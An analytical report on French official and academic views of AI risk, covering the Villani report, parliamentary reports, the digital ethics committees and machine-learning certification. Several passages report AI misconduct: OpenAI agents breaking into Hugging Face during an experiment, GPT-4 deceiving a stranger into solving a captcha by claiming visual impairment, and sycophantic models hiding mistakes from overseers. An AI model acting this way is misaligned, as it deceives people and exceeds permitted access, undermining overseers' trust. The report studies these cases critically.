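Other speakers at that conference held views similar to Jordan's. HEC Paris reports that they thought AI was still far from surpassing human intelligence, and that generative models would not get it there. Laurence Devillers, a professor at Sorbonne University and a researcher at the CNRS, accuses the people who sell AI of using talk of superintelligence as marketing. DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025) takes its title from an interview with her at a conference in Marseille. Her accusation could be fair even if the speakers at the first conference turned out to be wrong about the technology.

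In October 2025 the Collège de France, a Paris institution known for its free public lectures, held a symposium where Jordan spoke. The economist Philippe Aghion, who had won a share of a Nobel prize that week, addressed the question directly in Aghion (2025), *Should we fear AI?* The philosopher Daniel Andler asked whether artificial general intelligence was a "mirage or false connection", both skeptical options. Another philosopher, Anne Alombert, spoke about how AI might deform the mind.

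Giuseppe Longo, a mathematician and computer scientist at the École normale supérieure in Paris, raises a related worry in *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*. He compares language models to hurricanes, since in both, patterns emerge from many interactions. He argues that this differs irreducibly from how evolution and human beings produce something new. His worry is political. He thinks automatically generated text may hide the fact that people have given up thinking, and that a "digital empire" gains from it.

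On a view like Longo's, the danger comes from the people and institutions that rely on these systems, and the idea of a machine pursuing its own ends seems confused. But a system that creates nothing new can still do harm. For example, it can find a hole in a company's security by recombining things that people have already written. So even if Longo's argument about creativity is correct, it offers little reassurance about control.

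The CEA responded to the Hugging Face breach within weeks, publishing *Les grands modèles de langage sont-ils (aussi) des hackeurs ?* ("Are large language models hackers too?") on its website on 6 August 2026. In it, Cédric Gouy-Pailler, who runs the AI programme at CEA-List, the CEA's institute for digital technology, explains what the incident shows about how AI systems work, whereas Jordan talked mostly about how OpenAI works. The introduction puts the idea that AI systems have become hackers in the conditional, which French writers use for claims they don't vouch for. Because the explainer appeared on the CEA's own site, it is closer to an institutional statement than Jordan's interview is, but it is still one expert's reading of one incident.

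### Six French signatures

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its list of signatories is the easiest place to find scientists who take that risk seriously. Excluding people who gave a company as their affiliation, six signatories worked in France, about 45 in Britain and about 36 in Canada. Britain has roughly as many people as France, and Canada has far fewer.

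The best known of the six is Joseph Sifakis of the CNRS and the university in Grenoble, who shared the 2007 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on verification. He therefore links the safety community's main concern to a field in which France is strong. Two others were research directors at the CNRS: Simon Thorpe in Toulouse, who studies vision in brains and machines, and the biologist J. Mark Cock. Vincent Corruble taught computer science at Sorbonne University, Mounîm El-Yacoubi was a professor at Institut Polytechnique de Paris, and Franck Varenne taught philosophy in Rouen. The Center lists only Thorpe, Corruble and El-Yacoubi as AI scientists. Nobody on the list gave Inria or the CEA as an employer.

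When Cerf asked Jordan whether young researchers really shared Coxon's fear, Jordan said that researchers did not, and that the people who did were young company staff who often weren't engineers. These six were established academics, so he was wrong about at least a few people in his adopted country. Their signatures don't show much more than that, because the sentence they signed mentions neither loss of control nor any policy. Someone who worried only about terrorists using AI to make a pathogen could have signed it.

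Later statements had different aims. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable and the public supports it, according to SpaceDaily. The October 2026 letter contains a milder proposal, for an international body to set containment standards and track failures. A researcher who agreed with Jordan about bad engineering could endorse much of that letter and still regard extinction as a fantasy. A country's share of the signatures could therefore rise from one statement to the next without anyone becoming more worried.

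Signatures also spread through acquaintances. AFP counted 225 signatories on the morning the 2026 letter came out. Later that day, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), an article on the Canadian news site BetaKit, put the total above 400, including nearly 70 Canadians. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that the scientists drafted the letter after talking to people in AI and security. Neither report gives a figure for France. In 2023, 15 of the 36 Canadian signatories gave their affiliation as the University of Toronto, where Hinton is an emeritus professor. That was more than twice the number from all of France, and it is hard to believe that opinion in Toronto and Paris differs that much.

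Lists of names also don't show who refused to sign, or why. A French scientist might share the fear but not want to appear next to Altman and Amodei, who signed in 2023, or Steve Bannon, who signed in 2025. Counting by employer also produces odd results, such as classing the French roboticist Jean-Claude Latombe as American because he signed in 2023 as a Stanford professor.

Still, the difference between six and 45 is too large to come from a few missed invitations or awkward co-signatories. The most likely explanation is that scientists in France have fewer contacts in the safety community than scientists in Britain do. The difference is good evidence of that social distance, but it only weakly suggests that scientists in France disagree with the safety community.

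A survey would be a better guide to beliefs than signed statements, because it can include people who would never sign anything. Existing surveys have little data on France. At most about 1,200 respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey were in the European Union. If one in six of them worked in France, the French sample would be about 200. If those 200 answered like everyone else, about six named existential risk as their biggest worry, and a difference of three either way could easily be chance.

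## What did the Villani report and later official reports say about risk?

French official reports on AI have mostly treated fear of superintelligence as a misunderstanding to clear up. The best known, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (2018) by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, led to the national AI strategy. Two other members of parliament had put the same view of risk more bluntly a year earlier, but Villani's report brought it money and readers, and people often credit him with setting the French way of thinking about AI risk.

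### "Just a fantasy"

OPECST is an office of the French parliament in which deputies and senators study scientific questions. In March 2017 it unanimously adopted a report on AI by Claude de Ganay, a conservative deputy, and Dominique Gillot, a Socialist senator. The English summary, *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence* (2017), begins by discussing an open letter that 700 researchers and entrepreneurs had signed in January 2015. De Ganay and Gillot wrote that the letter's warning had no scientific basis or serious argument behind it, and that it had fed irrational anxieties. This was a harsh judgment of a letter that mostly praised AI's benefits and asked for research to make AI systems do what people want. The research agenda attached to the letter included verification, a subject in which French laboratories are strong.

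De Ganay and Gillot wrote of superintelligence that "the reality of this threat is uncertain" in the long run, but that its arrival in the short or medium term was "just a fantasy". Someone who expected superintelligence in 2060 could have agreed with both statements. But none of their 15 proposals directly prepares for the long-run threat. They advised against excessive legal constraints on AI research in the first proposal, asked for European champions in the seventh, and called for vigilance about "extravagant and alarmist" uses of the concept of AI in the last.

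The reports were mainly concerned with public acceptance. They attributed resistance to AI largely to unfounded alarm, and recommended school lessons, television programmes and public information campaigns to counter it. They also called for safe, transparent and fair algorithms, and acknowledged that AI carried real risks. But a government that follows this advice will tend to see a scientist who warns of catastrophe as adding to the unfounded alarm.

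The data protection authority, the CNIL, took a calmer approach. A 2016 law had given it the task of examining the ethics of digital technology, and it organised public debates and workshops around the country. In the title of its December 2017 report, it asked how humans could "keep the upper hand" over algorithms. It was concerned with algorithms already in use and the officials and companies that relied on them.

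### Six months, ten cities and a chief rabbi

In September 2017 the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, gave Villani six months to propose an AI strategy. Villani had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2010. Four of the mission's named members came from the French Digital Council, an official advisory body. Two others were Marc Schoenauer, a machine-learning researcher at Inria, and Bertrand Rondepierre, an engineer at the defence procurement agency.

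The team travelled to places including Palo Alto, Beijing, London and Tel Aviv, and heard from hundreds of people. The Villani report lists them all, including Yann LeCun, Amnesty International, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the chief rabbi of France and the founder of LinkedIn. The team also met Stuart Russell, a leading figure in the safety community, who helped to choose the AI clusters six years later. Nobody on the list gave the Future of Humanity Institute or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an employer.

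The report has six parts, plus annexes on five sectors. Villani's team wanted companies to pool their data, with the state as a trusted intermediary, and wanted industrial policy to focus on health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. For research, they proposed the institutes that became the 3IAs, a supercomputer, and at least a doubling of starting salaries. They also proposed a public laboratory to study how AI changes jobs, a way for citizens to compare the environmental footprints of digital services, and a target of 40% women among students in digital subjects.

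The Villani report's introduction describes the Singularity, the idea that machines will one day improve themselves beyond human understanding or control, as a "myth". It notes that prominent people in AI promoted this and similar ideas, then turns to California's dominance of the field and the danger that France would become a "digital colony". The report therefore presents talk of the Singularity as part of a foreign ideology and does not examine it as a prediction.

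The words "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear in the Villani report's introduction, summary or ethics chapter. The ethics chapter puts AI's "existential threats" to humanity in quotation marks and calls discussion of them "purely speculative". It adds that debate tends to focus on the everyday algorithms that choose people's news or decide on their credit. That was a fair description of the debate in 2018, but it is not evidence about whether the threats are real.

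The team was willing to speculate about some risks. It called AI's environmental impact urgent because by 2040 the world's data storage might need more silicon than the world produces. That forecast at least extrapolated a measurable trend, unlike most predictions of superintelligence at the time. But Villani himself wrote in *A principled approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that nobody could tell how fast AI would develop. This uncertainty is good reason both to distrust confident predictions of superintelligence and to monitor the possibility.

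The report also contains science fiction that Villani's team commissioned or borrowed from two writers. In a story by Anne-Caroline Paucot, a film producer keeps groping an actress, so she kills him by programming his self-driving car to drive off the cliffs at Étretat. The press blames the car's AI, and nobody suspects murder. Paucot writes in her introduction that machines have no ethics or intelligence except what people lend them when designing them. The ethics chapter is close to this view, because nearly all the dangers it describes come from the people who build AI systems or rely on them.

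### The ethics chapter

Villani's team started with the problem of "black boxes". In older software, a programmer writes the rules, such as refusing a loan to anyone below a certain income, and can check afterwards which rule applied. A deep neural network learns up to millions of parameters from examples, and it is almost impossible to follow a decision through them. The team wanted the state to fund research on models that are easier to explain, clearer interfaces, and what people find satisfying in an explanation. They took these three themes from a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency.

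The first theme overlaps with interpretability, which safety researchers study partly to find out whether a model is deceiving its overseers. Villani was concerned about people refused a loan, a job or a flat, who deserve to know why. Work for one purpose may help with the other, but only up to a point, because a loan applicant needs the reasons for a single decision and an overseer needs to know what the model will do in new situations.

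The next proposal was a body of certified public experts who could audit algorithms for courts and regulators, often without needing the source code. To check a recruitment site for sexism, they could submit large numbers of invented CVs for men and women with the same careers, then compare the interviews and salaries offered. If necessary, the law could force the company to open its system to such tests. Evaluators of frontier models use a similar method, sending a model thousands of requests and recording how often it helps with something dangerous. Villani's auditors would have looked for different harms, but France would have had people with relevant skills and the legal power to use them.

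The Villani report's most detailed evidence of risk concerns discrimination. Villani's team cited an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit another crime. The investigation found that COMPAS wrongly rated black people as high-risk about twice as often as white people. The team proposed that developers carry out a "discrimination impact assessment", modelled on the privacy assessments that European law already required for some data processing. It also proposed ethics courses to teach engineering students to recognise moral problems that the law does not settle.

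The Villani report also pointed out a gap in data protection law, which protects individuals but not groups. A company can use neighbourhood statistics to decide where to send its couriers, and the police can use them to decide where to send patrols. These decisions affect everyone in the area, even though nobody's personal data was misused. Villani therefore wanted collective rights over data, and class actions that could win compensation as well as stop an abuse.

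A section called "How do we stay in control?" comes closest to the safety community's vocabulary. Its French title is similar in wording and meaning to that of the CNIL's report. Villani's team imagined a judge deciding whether to free a prisoner whom an algorithm has labelled dangerous. The judge can follow the algorithm, or free the prisoner and take the blame if something goes wrong, so most judges would feel some pressure to follow it. The team asked whether there were decisions that society should never hand over to machines, and wanted a human to remain responsible at every stage.

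Most safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean machines resisting their operators, which does not happen in this example. But people could also lose control of AI by handing over one decision after another until nobody can take them back. Villani's team identified an early stage of that process. They worried about its effects on prisoners and on judges' independence, but did not ask where it might lead if the systems became much more capable.

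The same section deals with autonomous weapons. France had started the United Nations discussions on them in 2013 and wanted to lead on regulation without giving up advanced weapons of its own. Villani's team proposed a scale of autonomy that would exclude landmines, missile defences and remotely operated systems. The public mainly feared a weapon that could adapt to any situation as a person can, but the team noted that many experts thought this a long way off and very unlikely. The team still recommended an observatory to monitor the spread of autonomous weapons, like those for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It warned that anyone with a grounding in AI could turn civilian components into a weapon.

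The Villani report's treatment of autonomous weapons is hard to reconcile with its treatment of existential threats. The worst outcomes were remote and disputed in both cases, but the report proposed an observatory only for weapons. The most likely explanation is that diplomats were already negotiating about weapons, so France had a position to defend, while no ministry was working on superintelligence in 2018.

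The last proposal was a national ethics committee for digital technology, modelled on the one that has advised on medicine and biology since 1983. Villani suggested that the two committees could give joint opinions on subjects such as transhumanism.

### What the government took up

President Macron responded by promising €1.5 billion for AI by 2022, according to European Scientist's *Europe trapped in the artificial intelligence paradox*. Researchers benefited most, gaining the 3IA institutes and the Jean Zay supercomputer. The government also appointed a national coordinator for the strategy, as Villani had suggested, and a pilot version of the digital ethics committee began work at the end of 2019. The Cour des comptes judges that the strategy's first phase covered only some of the issues Villani had raised.

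The proposal for public auditors was taken up more slowly. In 2020 the government created PEReN, a small office whose data scientists help regulators examine online platforms and their algorithms. Its job is narrower than the one Villani proposed for the auditors, and the government also had other reasons to create it. But PEReN is now one of the bodies that make up INESIA, so French evaluation of advanced AI grew partly out of worries about unfair algorithms.

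### The AI Commission of 2024

By 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the one-sentence statement on extinction, an official report could no longer limit its discussion of existential risk to half a sentence. That September the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, announced an AI commission led by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. According to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, the commission's task was to help put France "at the forefront of the AI revolution".

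Several of its 15 members worked for AI companies or had close ties to them. They included LeCun, then at Meta, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, and Cédric O, a former digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral. Others came from public research, such as Isabelle Ryl, the director of PRAIRIE, and Gaël Varoquaux of Inria. Franca Salis-Madinier was a trade unionist. None of the members came from an organisation devoted to catastrophic risk. Villani's team had heard from at least five of the 15, including LeCun, in 2017 and 2018.

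The commission delivered its report in March 2024 and called existential risks hypothetical. This is true in the sense that no AI has caused an existential catastrophe. But a meltdown is also hypothetical at a nuclear plant that has never had one, and France spends a great deal to prevent meltdowns. Anyone who wants to give a hypothetical risk low priority needs to show that it is improbable or too distant to do anything about.

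The French Artificial Intelligence Commission began the introduction to its report by pointing out that AI dates back to the 1950s and that people already use it everywhere. That is reassuring about AI in general, but it is little evidence about systems that did not exist in the 1950s. *Our AI* (2024), another English version of the report, has headings that include a principle of responsibility, a call for humanism, "the worrying weakness of France and Europe" and "Innovating to control our future". Control here seems to mean a country's power over its own future, which France would gain by building more AI, whereas for the CNIL it had meant people's power over algorithms.

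The commission asked for €5 billion of public money a year for five years. Each year's spending would have been more than three times what Macron promised in 2018 for the whole first phase. Despite its doubts about extinction, the commission also proposed a World AI Organization to evaluate and oversee AI systems, according to the newsletter Dr AI. Many people in the safety community would welcome such a body, and the scientists' letter of October 2026 asked for something similar.

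### Parliament returns to the subject

Members of parliament also wrote reports on generative AI, including *Les défis de l'intelligence artificielle générative* by Philippe Pradal and Stéphane Rambaud, which the National Assembly's law committee published in February 2024. According to its full title, the report examined the protection of personal data and the use of generated content.

OPECST took a broader view. The presidents of both chambers had asked it for a new study, and it appointed two deputies and two senators to write one as a continuation of the 2017 report. According to OPECST's minutes of the meeting that examined the new report, it returned to the subject because AI is constantly changing. In their summary, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin compare the French strategy with nearly 20 others and analyse about ten proposals for governing AI worldwide. Five of their 18 recommendations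 were meant for the Paris summit of February 2025. They also return to AI's strong presence in science fiction, in keeping with their predecessors' interest in "demystifying" AI. But de Ganay and Gillot had wanted as little regulation of research as possible, while their successors, seven years later, were discussing which international body should govern AI.

### Did Villani set the French frame?

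The wording of the 2017 reports is strong evidence that he did not. De Ganay and Gillot had already called fears of imminent superintelligence a fantasy, and the CNIL had already defined control as a matter of human responsibility for algorithms. Some of the same people also worked on official reports before and after the supposed turning point. *Anticiper les impacts économiques et sociaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (Hindi and Janin, 2017), an earlier official report on AI and jobs, lists four rapporteurs. Three of them, Charly Berthet, Anne-Charlotte Cornut and François Levin, joined Villani's team six months later. Villani openly acknowledged the earlier work, and he praises the quality of de Ganay's report in OPECST's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès*, the record of a later hearing with the strategy's coordinator.

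The Obama White House had reached the same conclusion in October 2016. Its report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, said that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. The report described the fear that an AI might design better AIs, which would design better ones still, until humans lost control and perhaps died out. But it argued that the right policies for the near future were almost the same whether or not this fear was justified. It also recommended research on longer-term risks and the development of a mature field of AI safety engineering.

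American officials could dispute that reasoning if they found it weak. French officials had much less to dispute, because Villani's introduction and ethics chapter name the fear without explaining why anyone holds it. Candidates for senior posts in local government were still reading Villani's report in 2025. The first document in CNFPT's *3ème concours d'administrateur territorial* (2025), an exam paper on AI and local economies, was 14 pages of the report, including the page on the "myth" of the Singularity.

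## What have the national digital ethics committees said about chatbots and generative AI?

France's official ethics committees began considering chatbots in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. Their members feared that people would mistake machines for persons and that companies would exploit this. Like AI safety researchers, the committees have considered behaviour such as lying and flattery, but they have said almost nothing about people losing control of AI.

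### From CERNA to CCNEN

CERNA, the oldest of the committees, belonged to Allistene, an alliance of French computing research organisations, and advised scientists on the ethics of their work. In its first report, *Éthique de la recherche en robotique*, CERNA argued that new ethical rules for robots could soon be out of date, and that it was better to make ethics an inseparable part of research.

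In July 2019 the prime minister asked the national bioethics committee, the CCNE, to start examining digital technology as a whole, as Villani had proposed. A pilot committee, CNPEN, followed that December. Its 27 members included computing specialists, philosophers, doctors and lawyers, and its work on chatbots continued CERNA's, according to CNPEN's *Les enjeux éthiques des agents conversationnels* (2020). CNPEN could take questions from ministers or choose its own. A working group then drafted an opinion, sometimes with outside experts, and the full committee debated the drafts at monthly meetings (CNPEN, 2022). The prime minister picked medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and chatbots as the first three subjects.

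The government made the arrangement permanent in May 2024 by creating CCNEN. The committee's press release, *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024), called France the first nation with a national ethics committee for digital technology. But the prime minister did not appoint the committee's 20 members until September 2025. They came from research, law, economics, philosophy, health, charities and industry, according to CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025). The president is Claude Kirchner, a computer scientist who had directed CNPEN.

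None of these committees can make rules. OECD's *National Consultative Committee on Digital Ethics and AI* lists the permanent committee's planned tasks as writing reference documents, making recommendations to public authorities and raising awareness. Ministers and companies can ignore an opinion, so its influence depends on who reads it and where the committee's members go next. One reader was the CNRS's own ethics committee, which credited CERNA and CNPEN with clarifying the issues when it decided to examine robots and chatbots itself (Comité d'éthique du CNRS, 2024).

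### Chatbots before ChatGPT

CNPEN's members unanimously adopted *Ethical issues of conversational agents* in September 2021, when most chatbots still followed scripts. The opinion contains 13 recommendations, ten design principles and 11 research questions. It starts from the observation that people treat anything that talks as a person. Users already did this in 1966 with ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist by turning their own words back into questions. Telling users that they are talking to a machine helps, but some become attached to it anyway. CNPEN therefore recommended that manufacturers both inform users and make chatbots less like people. The European Commission had proposed a legal duty to inform users five months before the opinion was adopted.

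One sentence in the opinion sounds like a warning from the AI safety community. CNPEN wrote that if people held chatbots responsible for what they do, "novel uncontrollable agents" might emerge that ignored existing norms. These agents would escape control because people had stopped blaming the manufacturer, which could happen even with a machine that wasn't very intelligent. The committee proposed monitoring the spread of "virtual characters" and perhaps regulating them.

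CNPEN's example of manipulation is a chatbot that refuses to order fast food for a user who has not exercised enough. It could pretend that the restaurant has run out of food, or it could give its medical reasons. The committee thought that hidden deception violates people's autonomy even when it does them good. It recommended that manufacturers of chatbots meant to influence behaviour disclose this and obtain consent, which users could withdraw at any time. It also recommended that manufacturers try to make threats and malicious manipulation technically impossible. The consent rule cannot cover influence the manufacturer doesn't know about, and a chatbot that learns from its conversations may find ways of influencing people that nobody planned.

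The committee found attachment to chatbots harder to assess. Some patients confide in a chatbot more easily than in a psychiatrist because it doesn't seem to judge them. This can help their treatment, but it can also make them dependent. The committee described a Japanese product, Gatebox, in which a hologram plays the user's "virtual girlfriend", turns on the lights and sends messages. It wanted the authorities to regulate chatbots in toys, and it wanted medical chatbots to be impossible to confuse with a doctor. It also asked for research on long-term effects, such as whether people who get used to curt, simple sentences from chatbots might start talking to each other in the same way.

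The opinion also discusses "deadbots", chatbots that imitate a dead person. A young Canadian had used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to simulate conversations with his dead girlfriend. A Japanese company had offered bereaved families a robot with a printed mask of the dead person's face, which worked for 49 days, the traditional period of mourning. Unlike a photograph, a letter or this robot, which repeated recorded speech, a deadbot can say things the person never said. CNPEN wanted a public debate before parliament legislated, rather than a ban. It also wanted technical rules on the dead person's consent, the use of their data, the chatbot's name and vocabulary, and how long it could run.

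### Generative AI in 2023

In February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT, the digital minister Jean-Noël Barrot asked CNPEN about generative AI. The committee adopted its answer, *Ethical issues of generative artificial intelligence systems* (2023), on 30 June. It contains 10 recommendations for designers and 12 for governments, mostly about systems that produce text. The working group had heard seven people, including Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and two people from Google, but nobody from OpenAI or from an organisation devoted to AI safety.

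The committee attributed false answers to how language models work. A model learns which pieces of text tend to occur together, and nothing checks whether a sentence is true. Google's LaMDA, for instance, produced the correct statement that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, then added the false one that he had brought back moon rocks. CNPEN wanted designers to choose training texts by explicit quality criteria and to be open about their use of machine-written text. Choosing better texts would reduce the errors a model copies, but a model trained only on accurate texts can still combine them into a false statement.

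The committee also feared that, because training data contains more English than French, English-language culture would influence the answers people get in French. In BLOOM, a multilingual model trained on Jean Zay, 30% of the text was English and 12.9% French, and the imbalance is usually far greater. The committee asked for comparisons between multilingual and single-language models.

CNPEN also wanted the law to require watermarks, so that people could tell machine-written text from human writing. A model usually has several plausible choices for the next word. A watermark slightly skews these choices according to a hidden rule, and software that knows the rule can detect the pattern in a long enough text. CNPEN wanted watermarks that are hard to erase and that any checking program can read, whichever company made the model. It admitted that these aims conflict and that no watermark is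 certain to work. Open models, which CNPEN supports, make the problem worse, since anyone who runs one on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

One of the references for this technique is a lecture on AI safety that the American computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave to an effective altruism group in Texas. So the committee's members knew of at least some work from the safety community and used it when they found it useful.

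CNPEN wanted both the company that trains a model and any company that builds a product with it, such as a chatbot that gives legal advice, to be legally accountable. It wanted moral responsibility to extend to the designers and developers as well. It also asked the European Union to treat generative AI and its underlying models as high-risk under the AI Act, which was then being negotiated. Free models released for non-commercial use would be exempt from this category, but their designers would still have to evaluate them and be transparent about them. CNPEN's last recommendation was to create a standard measure of AI's environmental footprint.

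The opinion does not list loss of control among the risks. It mentions artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least comparable to human intelligence, as an ambition of OpenAI and Google. It calls this an "unattainable but still fascinating horizon", but gives no argument that it is unattainable. Its references include *Le mythe de la singularité*, a book by Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who was a member of the committee, against the idea of the Singularity. The committee accused ChatGPT's designers of stirring up both hopes and fears to avoid concrete problems and strengthen their position in debates on regulation.

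CNPEN chose these subjects itself; the minister did not impose them. It wrote that it had selected the issues that seemed most important in the light of experience so far, which favours harms that have already happened. Another recommendation has the same effect because it asks designers to keep restrictions on models proportionate to "proven risks", and no one can wait for a catastrophe to prove that the risk was real. The committee also cited the German philosopher Hans Jonas on how technology changes faster than people can foresee its consequences, but it left out his argument that a bad forecast should count for more than a good one when humanity's future is at stake.

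### The 2026 report on vulnerabilities

On 20 February 2026 Anne Le Hénanff, the minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, asked another official body, the national council on AI and digital technology (CIANum), to form a commission on generative AI and human vulnerability. The psychiatrists Amine Benyamina and Raphaël Gaillard chaired it with Serena Villata, a computer scientist at the CNRS who studies hate speech and propaganda. Villata joined CNPEN in 2019 and CCNEN in 2025, according to an interview in CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables*. Célia Zolynski, a law professor and one of the six other members, had also served on CNPEN.

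The commission held 55 hearings and delivered its report, whose title means "protect without preventing", to President Macron on 10 November. *Protéger sans empêcher*, the summary by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (CIANum), begins with risks to individuals. People run up a "cognitive debt" when they let AI think, write and decide for them. Flattering chatbots that imitate people can make users emotionally dependent, and image generators make it cheap to produce fake sexual pictures, mostly of women. The commission considered minors especially vulnerable because their brains are still developing.

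Some of the summary's figures need careful reading. It cites MIT researchers' estimate that using a chatbot to write reduces "cognitive amplitude" by 55%. A drop during the task is weak evidence of lasting harm, since people also do less mental arithmetic while using a calculator. The summary also reports that 92% of teenagers admit to spending more time on these tools than they would like, a figure so high that the wording of the survey question may have influenced it.

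The commission's other findings concern society as a whole. According to the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, 73% of French people now use generative AI to get information, and 16% used it to refine their vote in the last municipal elections. Biased or manipulated answers could therefore affect public debate as well as individual readers. The commission also expects companies to make money differently. Social networks sell users' attention, whereas AI companies could profit from what they learn about users' emotions and psychological profiles. Vie publique's *IA générative : quelles vulnérabilités individuelles et collectives ?* calls this a move to an "economy of cognition".

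The 18 recommendations put the burden of protection on companies and the state instead of users and their families. Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) reports that the commission wants strict limits, from the design stage, on excessive flattery and imitation of humans, as well as AI lessons from an early age and a government protocol for responding quickly to disinformation. The commission would also require a multidisciplinary evaluation of consumer AI systems before companies put them on the market. Le Fil IA's *Pour rester en France, ChatGPT et Gemini pourraient devoir passer un examen* (2026), an AI-written digest of an article on the news site 01net, compares this evaluation to the approval of medicines and adds that professional tools would be exempt. It also mentions a proposal to give the authorities and approved researchers access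 to data on how companies train models and make money from them.

The table of contents shows that the first two chapters of CIANum's report cover individuals and society, with sections on toys, fraud, the press and public services. It also lists "loss of autonomy", which refers to the user's autonomy. No heading in these chapters mentions loss of control over AI or the use of AI to make weapons. This is weak evidence of what the members think about such risks, because the minister had asked them to continue a national discussion of democracy and the protection of minors online.

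### Flattery, deception and testing

The French commission and AI safety researchers come closest in their concerns about flattery, which safety researchers call sycophancy. Safety researchers trace it partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them and the model learns to agree. The commission mainly worries that companies will profit from this. Safety researchers also see a small failure of alignment, since the model learned to please users when developers wanted it to help them. They fear that a more capable model could win approval by hiding its mistakes from the people who check its work.

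A limit on flattery in companion apps would not address that fear, which applies just as much to a model that writes software and never flatters anyone. Psychiatrists are better placed to find out whether a lonely teenager will become dependent on a model, which can't be determined by counting how often it endorses wrong answers. But nobody could enforce a limit on flattery without a way to measure it, and safety researchers have worked on such measurements.

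The two groups disagree about what is happening when a chatbot appears to deceive someone. CNPEN's 2023 opinion mentions a test in which GPT-4 got a stranger to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out robots, by pretending to be visually impaired. The committee wrote that this created the "illusion" of lying. It had already argued in 2021 that a chatbot can't lie as a person does, because it has no understanding or intentions, and that researchers should describe its false statements in different terms from human lies. The distinction has a practical purpose, because treating the machine as the liar gives the manufacturer an excuse.

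But the stranger believed something false, and that belief got the model what it needed. Safety researchers usually care about this pattern, whether or not the model understands anything, because it could also mislead the people who supervise the model. The captcha episode came from a safety test by the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, which was examining whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself. The model had written in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot. CNPEN presented the episode as an example of unpredictable behaviour and did not mention the test's purpose. The committee did ask companies to study such behaviour before releasing a model, possibly with an independent "red team" that tries to provoke it, and to publish the results on the day of release. Safety researchers ask for much the same thing, although the committee's example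 of a dangerous output was hate speech.

The 2026 commission goes further and would make evaluation a condition of sale. Its evaluators would check whether a model harms users, while frontier-model testers check whether it helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons or attempts to evade control. A single procedure could cover both, since each requires access to the model before its release. But the proposed exemption for professional tools would be a serious obstacle, because companies give their AI agents much more freedom to act than consumer chatbots have. The evaluation would also not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, because they were part of an experiment and not on sale.

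## How does French industry certify machine learning, and is that AI safety?

Aircraft, trains and nuclear plants already need the kind of approval that the 2026 commission wants for consumer AI. Their makers must convince an authority that each critical system will do its job, and their methods assume that people wrote the software. Since 2018, French companies and public laboratories have been working out how to do this for software that learned its task from examples. They call the work trustworthy AI. It counts as AI safety in the broad sense, but much of it may not carry over to general-purpose models.

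### From requirement to line of code

Airliner software normally follows a standard called DO-178C. At its strictest level, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, engineers must be able to trace every requirement to particular lines of code and to tests, as Zietsman explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). They must also be able to trace every line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. Code that no requirement calls for counts as a defect even if it works perfectly.

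Suppose one requirement is that a warning must sound if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. An inspector can ask to see the lines of code that compare the altitude with 500, and the test that checks them. But in a neural network that recognises the runway in a camera image, one of the "black boxes" that worried Villani's team, none of the learned parameters corresponds to a requirement.

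*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft was caused by a failure in software certified under DO-178. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, are not exceptions, because the flight-control software did what its requirements specified and the requirements were wrong. Traceability offers little protection against mistakes in the requirements, and alignment researchers worry about the same kind of mistake.

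Other industries have different rules but a similar difficulty. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) compares several industries for a working group that included engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the railway company SNCF. The European standard for railway signalling software does not recommend AI above the lowest of its safety levels. French railway law also requires any change to leave the network at least as safe overall as before. That requirement could favour machine learning, since a company might only have to show that an obstacle detector does better than a human driver. But the company would first need good figures on how often drivers miss obstacles.

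A nuclear plant needs a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the plant is safe. Zietsman points out that the case must stay valid for as long as the plant operates and be reviewed again when conditions change. An operator that retrained a learned component every month would probably have to review the case just as often.

### Confiance.ai, DEEL and a certificate

The CEA began a strategy on trusted AI in 2018 because safety engineers and AI developers worked so differently, according to *No Trust without regulation!* (2023). The state then funded a much larger programme, Confiance.ai ("trust"), which ran from 2021 to September 2024 with a budget of €45 million. Nine of its 13 founders were companies, including Airbus, Renault, Thales and the gas supplier Air Liquide. The others were Inria, the CEA and two institutes that the state and industry fund jointly, IRT SystemX near Paris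 and IRT Saint Exupéry in Toulouse. None of the nine companies was in the business of developing general-purpose models. CEA-List counts 25 industrial and 17 academic partners in all, 120 published documents and more than 60 software components. The programme developed about half of those components itself.

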